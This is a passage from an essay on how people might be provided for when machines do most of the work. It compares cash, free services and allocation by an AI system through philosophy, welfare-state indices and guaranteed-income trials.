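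The allocator may not even have delivered every functioning. Basu and López-Calva discuss a suggestion by Foster and Sen that choosing is itself a functioning. If so, a nursing post that the cleaner picked from ten would be a different achievement from the same post assigned to her, because the allocator can supply the post but not her act of choosing it.

Kasy and Lehner identify two reasons to value autonomy: people usually do better by their own standards when they choose for themselves, and autonomy is valuable in itself. Defenders of the allocator might argue that choice is only a way of getting what we want, so a system that could predict our choices perfectly would make it unnecessary. Perfect prediction would remove the first reason but not the second, which does not depend on anyone making mistakes. Kasy and Lehner also report evidence, including from their own basic-income trial,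 that people's wellbeing depends partly on feeling in control.

People can keep their capabilities without making every choice themselves. The cleaner might be glad to let the allocator plan her meals, just as she might order a set menu in a restaurant. Unlike someone who never had the choice, she keeps the capability as long as she can look at the alternatives, change her mind and take the decision back.

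### Applying the approach to AI

Recent work on AI mostly considers systems with much less power than an allocator. Ratti and Graves propose judging medical AI tools by how they affect people's central capabilities, taking conversion factors into account. They compare AI to a bicycle, which greatly extends what people can do in the Netherlands but not in a desert. They also argue that an AI tool can shape people's freedom without doing anything wrong, by making some options visible and obscuring others. An allocator might let the cleaner have any of a thousand flats, but if she only ever sees the first three, the order of the list will largely determine which one she chooses.

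*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) likewise holds that people need both access to resources and the choice of which to use, how, and for what purpose. By either paper's standard, an allocator that supplied goods but made the choices itself would fall short. But Ratti and Graves offer their method to practitioners who want to go beyond what the law requires. Voluntary use may be enough for one tool in one hospital, but an allocator that controlled everyone's livelihood would need limits that its operators could not ignore.

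Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, builds autonomy into a standard result in economics. The first welfare theorem states that, under strong conditions, no one can rearrange the outcome of a competitive market so as to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. It normally measures how well off people are by their own preferences over goods. Perrier instead writes a person's welfare as

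Wᵢ(xᵢ, rᵢ, s),

where xᵢ stands for her goods, rᵢ for her rights over her own choices, and s for the surrounding institutions, such as rules against manipulation. An allocator could give the cleaner exactly the goods she would have bought and still make her worse off by reducing rᵢ.

Perrier also considers an AI "delegate" that chooses on someone's behalf. If the delegate's objective is U and her welfare is W, then D = U − W measures how far the delegate departs from her welfare. For D to be zero, the delegate must give her rights the same weight they have in W. An allocator that aims only to supply the best goods leaves out part of what is good for her, so we should not call it fully benevolent.

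Perrier proves that the first welfare theorem still holds for a competitive market if every part of autonomy that affects welfare has a price or falls under fixed rules. But the proof only covers comparisons between outcomes under the same institutions, so it cannot show whether the cleaner would be better off under an allocator or in a market, which are different institutions with different rights. Perrier also assumes rather than proves that autonomy matters to welfare, citing Sen, Nussbaum and others.

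### Tests for a system of provision

The capability approach suggests six tests for any system that guarantees people a living.

1. People with different bodies, homes and duties can actually use what they receive, as the neighbour could not use a bus ticket.
2. Each person has several options that differ in ways she cares about, including some that she may come to want later.
3. Nobody falls below a decent minimum in any central capability, and extra goods do not excuse the loss of a political voice.
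4. People can refuse, exchange or replace what they receive, and can take back any choice they have handed over.
5. Citizens can debate and change the priorities by which the system shares things out.
6. The system's defenders do not rely on surveys of satisfaction alone, especially among people who have never known anything else.

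## What cash, free services and direct allocation each give and take away

People can exchange cash for almost anything, so cash does better than free services or direct allocation on the test of whether people can refuse or replace what they receive. But exchange is only one of the economic liberties. The table compares the three on six of them. It assumes that taxes pay for the cash and the services, and that under direct allocation the law reserves production for the allocator.

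| Liberty | Cash | Free services | Direct allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning consumer goods | Kept, and poor people can buy more | Kept, but a free flat is hers to use, not to sell | Depends on whether the allocator gives things or lends them |
| Owning productive assets | Kept, but taxed | Kept, but taxed | Mostly lost |
| Exchanging | Kept | Kept, except for the services themselves | Small swaps at most |
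| Founding a firm | Kept, and failure costs less | Kept, but hard to use where the allocator supplies the same thing free | Lost |
| Choosing an occupation | Kept, and training is easier to afford | Kept, and tuition is free | She may do any activity, but not for pay |
| Refusing what is offered | She keeps the money and goes elsewhere | She may decline a service but gets nothing in its place | She may decline, but there is no other provider |

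With free services, the cleaner could lawfully open a canteen, but few people would buy her soup if the allocator gave soup away next door. She would keep the formal freedom to start the business but lose most of the real opportunity. The philosopher John Tomasi counts running a business among the basic liberties, so he would consider direct allocation unjust even if it fed people well.

Under direct allocation, a lot depends on whether people own what they receive or only borrow it. If the allocator gives the cleaner a coat, she can dye it or pass it on to her sister, but if it only lends her the coat, she needs permission to do either.

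### Van Parijs and the highest sustainable income

*Real Freedom for All* contains the fullest argument for the cash version. Van Parijs argues that a free society needs secure rights, self-ownership, and as many opportunities as possible for the person with the fewest. Libertarians could accept the first two conditions, but the third is more demanding. Opportunities include the lives people might lead as well as the goods they might buy, so free time counts.

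This is why he rejects a work test, which would restrict how people use their time. He also rejects a means test. Van Parijs and Vanderborght explain in *Basic income* that a benefit that tops up earnings to a fixed minimum falls by a dollar for every dollar a poor person earns, which amounts to a 100 per cent tax. That person may also be afraid to take a job that might not last, because it can take months to get the benefit back. Many people never claim the benefit at all. They cite a French report which found that only about half of those entitled to the country's means-tested minimum income received it. An allocator that already had everyone's income data could pay people without waiting for them to apply, but the 100 per cent tax would remain.

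The income should be as high as a society can sustain. Van Parijs would set taxes at the rate that raises the most money, provided the next generation ends up no worse off. Suppose people would earn $60,000 a year on average without tax, and their earnings fall by 1 per cent of that amount for each percentage point of tax. At a tax rate of t, the revenue per person is

60,000 × t × (1 − t).

A tax rate of 50 per cent raises the most, $15,000 per person. At 60 per cent the amount falls to $14,400 because people earn so much less.

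These figures are invented, but they show why Widerquist (2011), in *Why We Demand an Unconditional Basic Income*, finds the argument incomplete. The highest sustainable income might not cover basic needs, and $15,000 might not pay for the cleaner's rent and food. Widerquist also thinks real freedom is hard to measure. He starts instead from a person's effective power to refuse to work for others, which requires an income she can live on. This is closer to the cleaner's complaint about her supervisor, but it does not make a higher income affordable, though full automation might.

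People who work may object to supporting people who choose not to. Van Parijs replies that good jobs are scarce assets. Many employers pay more than they need to fill their posts, so people with jobs hold something others want and cannot get. In principle, society could auction the jobs and share the proceeds, and an income tax that funds a basic income does roughly the same thing. In *Justifying Basic Income*, his review of Van Parijs's book, Ian Gough sides with Stuart White, who argues that if jobs are valuable assets, people are owed a share of the jobs, not a payment for going without. Gough adds that everyone who can contribute to society should. These objections are strong today, but they would be much weaker if machines did the work, since nobody would have to work to support anyone else.

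Van Parijs prefers capitalism to socialism mainly because he thinks capitalism is more productive and can therefore fund a higher basic income. We have assumed a competent allocator, so that reason does not count against direct allocation. If the allocator could give the worst-off person more lives to choose from than a market could, his principle would favour the allocator.

Van Parijs's treatment of disability is less convincing. The cleaner's neighbour, who uses a wheelchair, would get extra money only if everyone, whatever they wanted from life, preferred the cleaner's abilities to hers. One person who sincerely preferred the neighbour's would rule it out. He expects such preferences to be so rare that they seldom matter, but whether the neighbour gets help with her bus problem should not depend on what a stranger wants. Gough also points out that these extra payments come before the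 basic income, so in a poor country they could leave no money for it.

### Cash or services

Van Parijs and Vanderborght favour paying people in cash because it takes less bureaucracy to distribute fairly than food or housing, and because it lets people decide what to buy and when. They make exceptions for basic education and health insurance, partly for people's own long-term good and partly because everyone benefits from healthy and educated neighbours. In il manifesto's *Basic income is a utopia of freedom*, Van Parijs calls universal schooling and health care a sort of basic income in kind, which he would not replace with cash.

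*The Anti-Paternalistic Case for Basic Income* quotes Matt Zwolinski, a libertarian supporter of cash, who says governments often provide goods because they do not trust poor people to spend money wisely. Van Parijs does not fully trust people either. He would pay a basic income in instalments rather than as a lump sum at the start of adult life, in case people wasted it when young and were destitute when old. Gough finds this hard to reconcile with Van Parijs's confidence in people's choices as consumers.

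Free services can cover large costs that fall on only a few people, which is a better reason to provide them than distrust of how people would spend cash. Suppose one person in a hundred needs a $50,000 operation. Dividing the money equally would give everyone $500, too little to pay for the operation. People could pool the money through insurance, but an insurer may refuse someone who is already ill. Free medical care gives everyone the option of treatment at the same total cost.

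Supporters of universal basic services would extend this approach beyond health and education. In 2017, a group at University College London proposed that Britain add housing, food, local transport and internet access, with the free housing and meals going to those most in need. They put the cost at about 2.3 per cent of national income. A basic income would need far more tax revenue, and Gough fears that a generous one would leave little for anything else. He would provide whatever meets the needs he thinks all people share, which are physical health and autonomy.

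With services, someone also has to decide what people need. The historians Anton Jäger and Daniel Zamora Vargas, whose book is discussed in American Affairs, argue that supporters of basic income gave up on deciding this collectively and left people to look after themselves in the market. This seems a fair description of what cash does, but it counts against cash only if citizens actually decide together what people need. If an AI allocator chose the services alone, the cleaner would have less say over her meals than she has in a supermarket.

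Randomised trials have compared cash with food directly. Jesse Cunha's *Testing Paternalism* (2014) examines a Mexican programme that gave some villages boxes of food and others cash. Families who received the boxes did not eat more food overall than those who received cash. The boxes slightly improved what women and children ate, but did not meaningfully improve their health. *Cash, Food, or Vouchers?* (2014), by Melissa Hidrobo and colleagues, compares the three in northern Ecuador. All of them improved people's diets. Food raised calorie intake most and vouchers increased variety most, but food was the most expensive to deliver.

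These results favour cash where shops are well stocked. But Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran (2019) found an advantage for food in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*. Compared with villages that got nothing, food prices fell by about 4 per cent in villages that received food boxes and rose very slightly in villages that received cash. Both kinds of aid let people buy more, but only the boxes brought more food into the village. The price difference was larger in poorer villages, where fewer sellers competed.

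Food boxes in rural Mexico are weak evidence about city flats, but the same mechanism could apply. If there are few empty flats and the allocator gives every tenant another $300 a month, landlords can take part of it by raising rents. If the allocator builds flats instead, rents should fall, even for people who do not live in them. So cash seems best where sellers can easily supply more, and services seem best where sellers cannot or where needs are very unequal.

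### Whether provision adds freedom or moves it

Cash and services both have to come from someone, and the philosopher Hillel Steiner argued that redistribution therefore cannot increase the total amount of freedom. The blog post *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006) sets out his reasoning. A person is free to do something only if she possesses the physical things it requires, or would possess them if she tried. If she does not possess them, other people do. So when one person is free to do something with a thing, others are unfree to do the same with it.

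If the allocator taxes a factory owner and gives the money to a cleaner, the cleaner may get the last seat on Friday's train to Glasgow, which the owner would otherwise have had. The owner then loses a freedom that the cleaner gains. If we measure freedom by adding up everyone's control over every seat, flat and bicycle, the total never changes. For Steiner, justice is therefore about how to distribute freedom, not how to produce more of it.

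Ian Carter thinks we can measure how much freedom people have overall. In *A measure of freedom* (1999), he observes that liberals who want to increase or equalise freedom already assume that it comes in amounts. In *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), he adds that the measure has to be independent of other things we value, such as wellbeing or respect for property. Otherwise "more freedom" would just mean more of those things. He criticises right-wing libertarians for confusing the promotion of freedom with the enforcement of existing property rights.

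On Carter's measure, people are freer the more combinations of actions they can perform, and this total can grow. Suppose ten things are for sale in a town at $100 each, such as a trip to Glasgow, an evening class and a bicycle repair, and nobody can use more than one of each in a month. The factory owner has $1,000 a month to spend on them, and the cleaner and her neighbour have $200 each.

The owner can buy any combination of the ten things, including none, which gives her 2¹⁰ or 1,024 options. The cleaner can buy nothing, any one thing or any two, which gives her 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. Now the allocator taxes the owner $200 and gives the other two women $100 each. The owner can no longer buy nine or ten things, so she loses 10 + 1 = 11 options. The cleaner and her neighbour can now each buy any three things, which adds 120 options for each of them. The total rises by 240 − 11 = 229.

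In the same example, a free service gives the cleaner fewer options than cash. If the allocator spent the $200 on a free evening class for each woman, the cleaner could take the class or not, and combine either choice with up to two of the other nine things. That gives her 2 × 46 = 92 options, compared with 176 if she gets cash. But if automation made all ten things cheap enough to give to everybody, each woman would have 1,024 options, as many as the owner had before the tax. She would still have no way to get an eleventh thing that the allocator did not supply.

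The result assumes that prices stay the same, the town can supply whatever people buy, and the tax does not reduce what the owner produces. If the train has only one seat, counting it as an option for all three women ignores the fact that only one of them can use it, which was Steiner's point.

Most importantly, the owner could buy almost everything. If the town sold a hundred different things instead of ten, she would lose about 19 trillion combinations when her budget fell from ten things to eight, while the other two women would gain only 161,700 each. The total would fall enormously, although the same amount of money had changed hands. So the fact that the rich have more than they need doesn't show that redistribution generally increases total freedom. Counting combinations gives that result only if extra money stops adding many options, or if we give less weight to combinations that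 hardly differ.

*Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* goes further and casts doubt on whether we can count actions at all. The right to marry the person of your choice could be one action or a very large number of them. If we count each occasion, red lights may stop people more often than a ban on voting does, but nobody thinks they are the greater loss of freedom. Carter treats what counts as one action as a problem for philosophy to solve. Solving it would help, but it would not tell us whether being free to vote matters more than being free to drive through a junction without stopping.

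Van Parijs's principle supports the transfer without requiring a total, because the cleaner has less than the owner and gains from it whether the town sells ten things or a hundred. Someone who cares about the total would also have to consider what the owner lost. Van Parijs's approach seems more reliable here, since the cleaner's new options are easy to identify and the total depends heavily on how we count.

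### What the leaders of AI companies propose

Several heads of AI companies have suggested ways to support people if machines do most of the work. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has promised a "universal high income". According to the economist Noreena Hertz, he told an investment forum in November 2025 that work would become optional and money almost irrelevant. His promise sounds like the cash version, but an income is useful only while money matters. If money became irrelevant, something else would have to decide who gets the flat with the river view, which would be closer to direct allocation. The promise also leaves open how high the income would be, who would own the robots and who could reduce the payments.

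Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, favours a "universal basic provision", which Hertz describes as something close to an entitlement to powerful AI systems and digital services. This is a form of free service, but it covers little of what the cleaner spends her wages on. An AI tutor could help her study nursing, but it would not pay her rent. The proposal also leaves open who would choose her system, and whether she could change its settings or take her records to another provider.

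Sam Altman's 2021 proposal for an American Equity Fund is more specific. Each year, large companies would pay a tax of 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of their land's value in dollars. Every adult citizen would receive money and shares from the fund. Nobody could make a binding promise to sell or pledge future payments, which would protect the cleaner from signing them away in a bad month.

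Hertz objects that Altman would share only the returns and leave ownership with a small elite. This does not seem quite right, because the tax would transfer shares. If the fund and the citizens kept them all, they would own about 22 per cent of each taxed company after ten years and half after about 28. But Altman did not settle who would vote with the fund's shares, so the public could own a large part of these companies and have no influence over them. Hertz makes a stronger objection when she asks who would pay people in countries without any leading AI firms.

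OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) revives the idea as a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI. According to The Next Web (2026), the fund would be national, partly funded by AI companies, and would pay citizens directly, much as Alaska pays its residents a dividend from its oil fund. OpenAI also wants people to have access to AI on a par with literacy or electricity, The Decoder reports, so the plan combines cash with a free service. But OpenAI leaves governments and companies to work out how to pay into the fund, as Noema notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. In the passage on the fund, OpenAI promises citizens a share in the returns but does not promise them a say in what the companies do.

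Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger transfer. The newsletter Law4Startups describes his bill as a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in stock, on the most important AI and robotics companies. If those shares carried votes, the government could have great influence over the companies, but citizens would control the machines only to the extent that they controlled the government.

This difference is easy to overlook when the question is how to fund an income. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, models an economy in which AI creates no new jobs and asks when its profits could pay for a basic income worth 11 per cent of national output. If the public receives 15 per cent of the revenue from AI capital, AI has to make automated work about five or six times as productive as existing automation does, but roughly three times is enough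 if the public receives about a third. The income is also easier to fund when a few firms dominate, because they make larger profits for the government to tax.

In Nayebi's model, the public can get its share by owning part of the AI capital or by taxing the profits at an equivalent rate. Both would pay the cleaner the same amount, but an owner can vote on how the company uses its machines, while someone who receives a tax-funded payment cannot unless the law separately gives her that right. The monopoly that makes her income easiest to fund would also leave her fewer companies to choose between. *Basic Income* (Van Parijs, 2004) mentions an older plan by the economist James Meade that avoids part of this problem. The state would own productive assets and pay everyone a dividend from the returns to spend in a market. The cleaner could then buy from whichever firm she liked, though she would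 still depend on whoever managed the state's holdings.

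## Welfare states that reduced dependence on the market

For more than a century, governments have guaranteed many people an income when they are old, ill or out of work. No country has yet paid its citizens a living from automated production, but these guarantees are the longest test we have of whether providing for people makes them less dependent on employers. Researchers measure this independence as decommodification, the degree to which people can keep an acceptable standard of living without selling their labour.

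### Labour as a fictitious commodity

The idea goes back to the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who defined a commodity in *The Great Transformation* (1944) as something people produce for sale. Labour does not fit this definition, because it is part of people's lives, and parents do not have children to supply the market with workers. Polanyi called it a fictitious commodity, along with land and money. A market economy still treats labour as an ordinary good, and when demand for it falls, workers may go hungry.

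In *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990), the sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen made this idea measurable. He points out that a seller can keep washing machines off the market until the price improves, but a worker with nothing else to live on cannot hold out for long (a few weeks, in the cleaner's case).

Polanyi's main example of a guarantee was the Speenhamland system, under which English parishes from 1795 topped up poor labourers' wages according to the price of bread. In Esping-Andersen's account, the system spared landless workers the kind of need that would have driven them to the mill towns, until the new Poor Law of 1834 made their survival depend on finding an employer. Polanyi thought it did the labourers little good, since farmers could pay them less and leave the parish to make up the difference. Fred Block and Margaret Somers (2003) argue in *In the Shadow of Speenhamland*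 that he trusted a biased official report and overestimated how many parishes used the system. The history is therefore shaky, but the worry about wages is reasonable. An allocator that only topped up low wages might subsidise the cleaner's employer, whereas one that paid her whether or not she worked would make it easier for her to turn the job down.

### How the index works

Esping-Andersen scored 18 rich democracies on their pensions, sickness benefits and unemployment benefits as they stood in 1980. For sickness and unemployment benefits, he looked at the replacement rate (the benefit as a share of a normal worker's after-tax wage), how long someone had to work to qualify, how many days they had to wait for the first payment, and how many weeks the payments lasted. For pensions, he looked at the minimum and standard replacement rates, the number of years of contributions required, and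 the share of the cost that individuals paid themselves.

Each feature earns a country 1, 2 or 3 marks, depending on how it compares with the other countries. Replacement rates count double, because he thought expected income matters most when people decide whether to work. He then multiplies the total by the proportion of the relevant population that the programme covers. A country's score for sickness benefits is therefore

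coverage × (2 × replacement rate + qualifying period + waiting days + duration),

where each term in the brackets stands for its marks. The highest possible score is 15, or 18 for pensions, which have two replacement rates.

Sweden scored 39.1 out of a possible 48, with 17.0 for pensions, 15.0 for sickness benefits and 7.1 for unemployment benefits. To score 15.0 for sickness benefits, it must have earned full marks on every feature and covered everyone. Its unemployment score was only average for the 18 countries. Swedish workers chose whether to join an unemployment fund, usually run by a union, and some did not. Lower coverage can reduce a score substantially, since a programme with 10 marks that covers 70 per cent of workers scores only 7.

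The table shows six countries' scores for 1980, with a mistake in the American total corrected.

| Country | Pensions | Sickness | Unemployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 17.0 | 15.0 | 7.1 | 39.1 |
| Netherlands | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 32.4 |
| Germany | 8.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 27.7 |
| United Kingdom | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 23.4 |
| United States | 7.0 | 0 | 7.2 | 14.2 |
| Australia | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 13.0 |

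Sweden had the highest total score of the 18 countries and Australia the lowest. The United States scored zero for sickness because it had no national sick pay. Esping-Andersen sorted the countries into three groups and linked high scores mainly to social democratic politics, middling scores to conservative and Catholic traditions, and low scores to liberalism.

Australia's position is largely due to how Esping-Andersen scored means-tested benefits, the kind Australia provided. He treated every means-tested programme as if it covered half the population. With full coverage, Australia would have scored 26.0, more than the United Kingdom. He marked such programmes down because a person loses her right to them if she has savings or other income. But Bambra argues in *Decommodification and the Worlds of Welfare Revisited* that the 50 per cent figure is arbitrary.

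Bambra also found that he had added up two totals wrongly. Japan's three scores come to 22.3, not 27.1, and the American ones to 14.2, not 13.8. Once she corrected these, Japan dropped into the lowest group, and the United Kingdom and Ireland moved up into the middle one.

The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and James Allan rebuilt the index from the same features of each programme. Their paper, *Welfare state decommodification in 18 OECD countries* (2006), reports likely errors in the original scores, less variation between countries and little sign of distinct groups. The gap between the most and least generous countries was probably smaller than the original range of 13 to 39 suggests, which matters much more to the case for the allocator than whether there are three kinds of welfare state.

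The index also ranks countries but doesn't show how free their people are in absolute terms. Most marks depend on the average across countries, so a country can lose marks without cutting its benefits if other countries become more generous.

### The decline of Swedish generosity

The newest comparable figures come from a project that tracks the same three kinds of programme in 21 countries. *Fifty years of welfare state generosity* (Scruggs and Ramalho Tafoya, 2022) describes the project, and *The End of Welfare States as We Know Them?* (Sowula, Gehrig and colleagues, 2023) uses its data up to 2019 to compare Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom.

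They find that Swedish unemployment benefits became about 40 per cent less generous between 1992 and 2019. The share of workers with unemployment insurance fell from about 87 per cent in 1998 to 66 per cent in 2019. By then, Sweden's score for unemployment benefits was slightly lower than Britain's had been in the early 1980s, under Margaret Thatcher. Across all three programmes, Sweden still scored higher than Germany, and Germany higher than Britain.

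Germany's stable score for unemployment covers only the first six months without work. Sowula and colleagues show that support fell for people who were out of work for longer. A single person who had earned an average wage and had been unemployed for one to two years received 55 per cent of her old income in 2004, 27 per cent in 2005 and 17 per cent in 2011.

Many jobseekers do not receive unemployment benefits. According to the OECD, only 12 per cent of American jobseekers received them before the pandemic, compared with about 30 per cent in the United Kingdom and around 60 per cent or more in Germany and Austria. The World Economic Forum (2018) put the figure for Sweden at 21 per cent, although about two-thirds of its workers had insurance. Jobseekers include people looking for their first job, who have not yet been able to build up a claim.

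### Whether people use the way out

The index leaves out the rule that matters most to the cleaner, how the benefit system treats people who quit. A country could therefore score very well and still penalise her for leaving her supervisor. In Germany, a worker who quits without good reason normally gets no unemployment benefit for 12 weeks, and in Britain she can lose her basic payment for about 13 weeks.

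The evidence is better on what people do once they are out of work. Raj Chetty (2008), in *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, separates two reasons why generous benefits lengthen unemployment. Benefits make a new job less rewarding, since a person gives them up when she takes it, and they let someone without savings keep looking when she would otherwise have to accept the first offer. Chetty attributes about 60 per cent of the effect to the second reason, although economists often take longer unemployment as a sign that people are avoiding work. His estimate rests partly on the finding that benefits lengthen unemployment much more among people with little money. For those people, benefits seem to give the freedom to turn down a job, as the case for the allocator assumes.

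A rule in Austria provided a cleaner test. Workers who lost a job after three years or more received two months' pay as a lump sum, which they kept even if they found work the next day. David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber (2007) compared workers on either side of the three-year threshold and found that those who received the payment found jobs 8 to 12 per cent more slowly. They used the money to wait, but the jobs they eventually took were no better on the available measures. Later research on longer benefits is mixed. Arash Nekoei and Weber (2017) found that nine extra weeks of benefits in Austria raised people's next wage by about 0.5 per cent, while Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender (2016) found that extensions in Germany lowered it slightly. People may value the extra time for its own sake, but we can't assume that it will lead them to better jobs.

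Benefits can also help people start firms. In 2002, France began letting unemployed people keep drawing benefits while they set up a business, and keep their remaining entitlement if it failed. Johan Hombert and colleagues (2020) found that many more people started firms, and that the new firms survived about as well as earlier ones. However, jobs in the new firms replaced jobs in existing ones almost one for one, so the reform gave more people the chance to run a business but did little for total employment.

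In 2005, Tennessee removed about 170,000 adults from its public health insurance. Craig Garthwaite, Tal Gross and Matthew Notowidigdo (2014) found a large rise in employment afterwards, especially in jobs that came with insurance. Presumably, some of these people had been able to stay out of work only because the state insured them.

More generous sick pay does not always reduce work. Sweden once abolished the unpaid first day of sick leave and raised benefits for short absences. Pettersson-Lidbom and Skogman Thoursie, in *Temporary Disability Insurance and Labor Supply*, find that people took fewer days off in total. They think this happened because short absences had become cheaper. If each new absence costs a day's pay, a worker who is nearly well has a reason to stay at home until she is sure she will not relapse.

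These studies compare people in similar circumstances under different rules, so they are better evidence about choices than national scores. But most cover people who had already lost their jobs. Randomised trials of guaranteed cash are closer to the cleaner's situation, since recipients could quit their jobs and still receive the cash.

### Dependence on a husband

Someone can also live without selling her labour if another person supports her. Esping-Andersen describes an American textile firm that opened a factory in Haiti in the 1970s and closed it within months, because the workers expected the boss, whom they called Papa, to repair a mother's burnt-down house or pay for a child's doctor. These workers relied on a patron for some protection against the market.

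In the early 1990s, feminist scholars argued that the index left out a much more common case. Esping-Andersen had defined decommodification as something "individuals, or families" could have. Suppose the cleaner gave up work to look after her mother and lived on a husband's wage. Her family might have an acceptable standard of living, but she would have to ask him for money and would build up no claim to insurance of her own.

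Jane Lewis's *Gender and the Development of Welfare Regimes* (1992) compared countries by how strongly their policies assumed that a man earned the family's living. The assumption was strong in Britain and Ireland, weaker in France and weakest in Sweden. Ann Orloff's *Gender and the Social Rights of Citizenship* (1993) proposed two further tests: whether women can get paid work, and whether they can set up and keep a household without a man's income. Orloff argued that taking a job made many married women more independent. The index treats dependence on wages as the problem, even though a wage may allow a woman to leave her husband.

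Other scholars, including Ruth Lister, developed the idea of defamilisation, the degree to which an adult can keep an acceptable standard of living without relying on her family. Researchers have measured it with indicators such as childcare places, paid leave and women's earnings.

Esping-Andersen accepted much of this. In *Social Foundations of Postindustrial Economies* (1999), he added measures such as childcare for children under three and home help for old people, and argued that his three groups still broadly held. This is a fair defence of the groups, but the index is still a poor measure of freedom, because a country's single score can cover both a husband with full entitlements and a wife with none.

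An allocator could avoid part of the problem by paying each adult separately, whatever her partner earned. But an income would not provide the care if the cleaner's mother needed help getting out of bed. Cash might even encourage the old division of labour between men and women. In 1998, Norway began paying parents who did not use state-subsidised childcare, and Pål Schøne (2004) found that mothers did somewhat less paid work as a result. The payment gave a real option to any mothers who had wanted more time with their children. For any who stayed at home because their husbands refused to, an allocator would do more by providing childcare.

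### Dependence on an official

Conditional benefits can replace an employer's power over people with an official's. Esping-Andersen describes how Otto von Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s, hoped state pensions would tie workers to the monarchy. The conditions for receiving benefits have often had little to do with need. Denmark once denied its means-tested pension to people who had not repaid earlier poor relief, and New Zealand refused assistance to some people because they had divorced.

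Today, the conditions mostly concern looking for work, and officials enforce them with sanctions, which stop or reduce payments. In 2016, Britain's National Audit Office reported that 24 per cent of people who claimed Jobseeker's Allowance between 2010 and 2015 had received at least one sanction. The risk also depended on who handled the case, as some contractors in the government's employment programme referred more than twice as many people for sanctions as others working with similar people in the same area.

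Prejudice can affect these decisions too. In *Deciding to Discipline*, Sanford Schram and colleagues (2009) gave Florida welfare case managers invented case files. A mark against a client, such as an earlier sanction, made the managers more likely to recommend punishing her if she appeared to be Black, but not if she appeared to be white. The United States leaves much of its welfare policy to the states, and *Fifty Worlds of Welfare* (2026) traces how benefit levels, eligibility and conditions have changed since 1994.

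Sanctions get people back to work sooner, as their defenders point out, and defenders also argue that sanctions reassure the taxpayers who fund the benefits. But Patrick Arni, Rafael Lalive and Jan van Ours (2013), in *How Effective Are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?*, followed Swiss jobseekers into their next jobs and found that those whose benefits had been cut earned less, kept the jobs for less time and had a lower income overall because of the sanction. So sanctions undo some of what Chetty found benefits could do, since they push people to take a job before they have found one that suits them.

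A better defence is that officials, unlike most American employers, have to follow rules that claimants can challenge. In 2019, Germany's Constitutional Court accepted cuts of 30 per cent to the basic benefit of people who failed to cooperate, but struck down the rules that allowed cuts of 60 per cent or more. The ruling protected claimants, though it came nearly 15 years after the rules took effect.

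### Wages, votes and unions

Welfare states depend heavily on taxes on wages, which gives them a reason for these conditions that an allocator with machines to do the work would not have. Even so, they have had room to be generous. Kenworthy's *Social policy and the least well-off* compares rich countries from 1979 to 2019 and finds no sign that larger social programmes slowed economic growth. But no country in the comparison paid everyone enough to live on without working.

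The people in these studies also lived in market economies. A Swede on sick pay could choose where to shop, and an unemployed Austrian was waiting for offers from several employers. We can therefore learn something from the findings about an allocator that pays cash or provides free services, but very little about direct allocation, under which workers would have no alternative employer.

The politics behind the benefits may be the hardest part of these welfare states to reproduce. Esping-Andersen attributes about 40 per cent of the variation in his scores to the strength of left-wing parties, and Scruggs told UConn Today that better-organised workers demand and get higher benefits. The benefits also help workers organise, because people who can survive a few months without pay can afford to strike. People in a fully automated economy could not defend their benefits by striking. Even in Sweden,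 which has strong unions and free elections, unemployment benefits became two-fifths less generous in under 30 years.

From 2015, Australia automated some welfare officials' decisions through a scheme known as Robodebt. It estimated claimants' fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income, then demanded money back from those who appeared to have claimed too much. The method gave wrong results for people with irregular hours, and the government raised about 470,000 debts that had no legal basis. The government repaid claimants after some of them took it to court. An allocator could make the same kind of mistake with everyone's income at once, so the people it wronged would need access to a court that it did not run.

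## What individuals did with guaranteed cash

The cleaner still has her job, unlike most people in the studies of welfare states, and she wants to know what she could do if money came every month whether or not she kept it. Several teams of researchers have come close to testing this. They chose people by lottery, followed them while they received a regular income for two or three years, and compared them with similar people who got little or nothing extra.

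### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

The most detailed American trial ran from November 2020 to October 2023. Two non-profit organisations paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and another 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined, and their households had an average income of about $29,900, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent. Recipients did not have to work, look for work or answer the researchers' questions. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues compared the two groups in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised January 2026), using surveys, employers' reports to the state and phone diaries.

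According to the University of Toronto, where Eva Vivalt teaches, OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments through OpenResearch, the non-profit behind the study. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has often said that some form of basic income may become necessary as AI replaces workers. He therefore had an interest in the results, but the researchers registered their analysis in advance, and their findings did little to promote basic income.

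The payments made people work a little less. About 63 per cent of the comparison group had a job, and the share among recipients was 4.1 percentage points lower. Recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. The payments reduced households' other income by about $3,200 a year, or 28 cents for each extra dollar they received. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and the researchers ruled out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or looking for work.

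The jobs recipients held were no better, even though having more to fall back on might have let them hold out for better ones. They did wait longer, with the average spell without work rising from 7.8 months to 8.6. The researchers used 35 measures of job quality, covering pay, benefits, security and daily life at work, and could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients reported slightly more shifts cancelled at less than a day's notice, though chance could explain the difference.

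The payments did only slightly more for some of the cleaner's other hopes. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so did not clearly rise. They were no more likely to complete a degree, although younger recipients may have studied a little more. In the comparison group, 12 per cent moved to a different part of the country for work or other reasons, and the payments raised that share by 1.8 percentage points.

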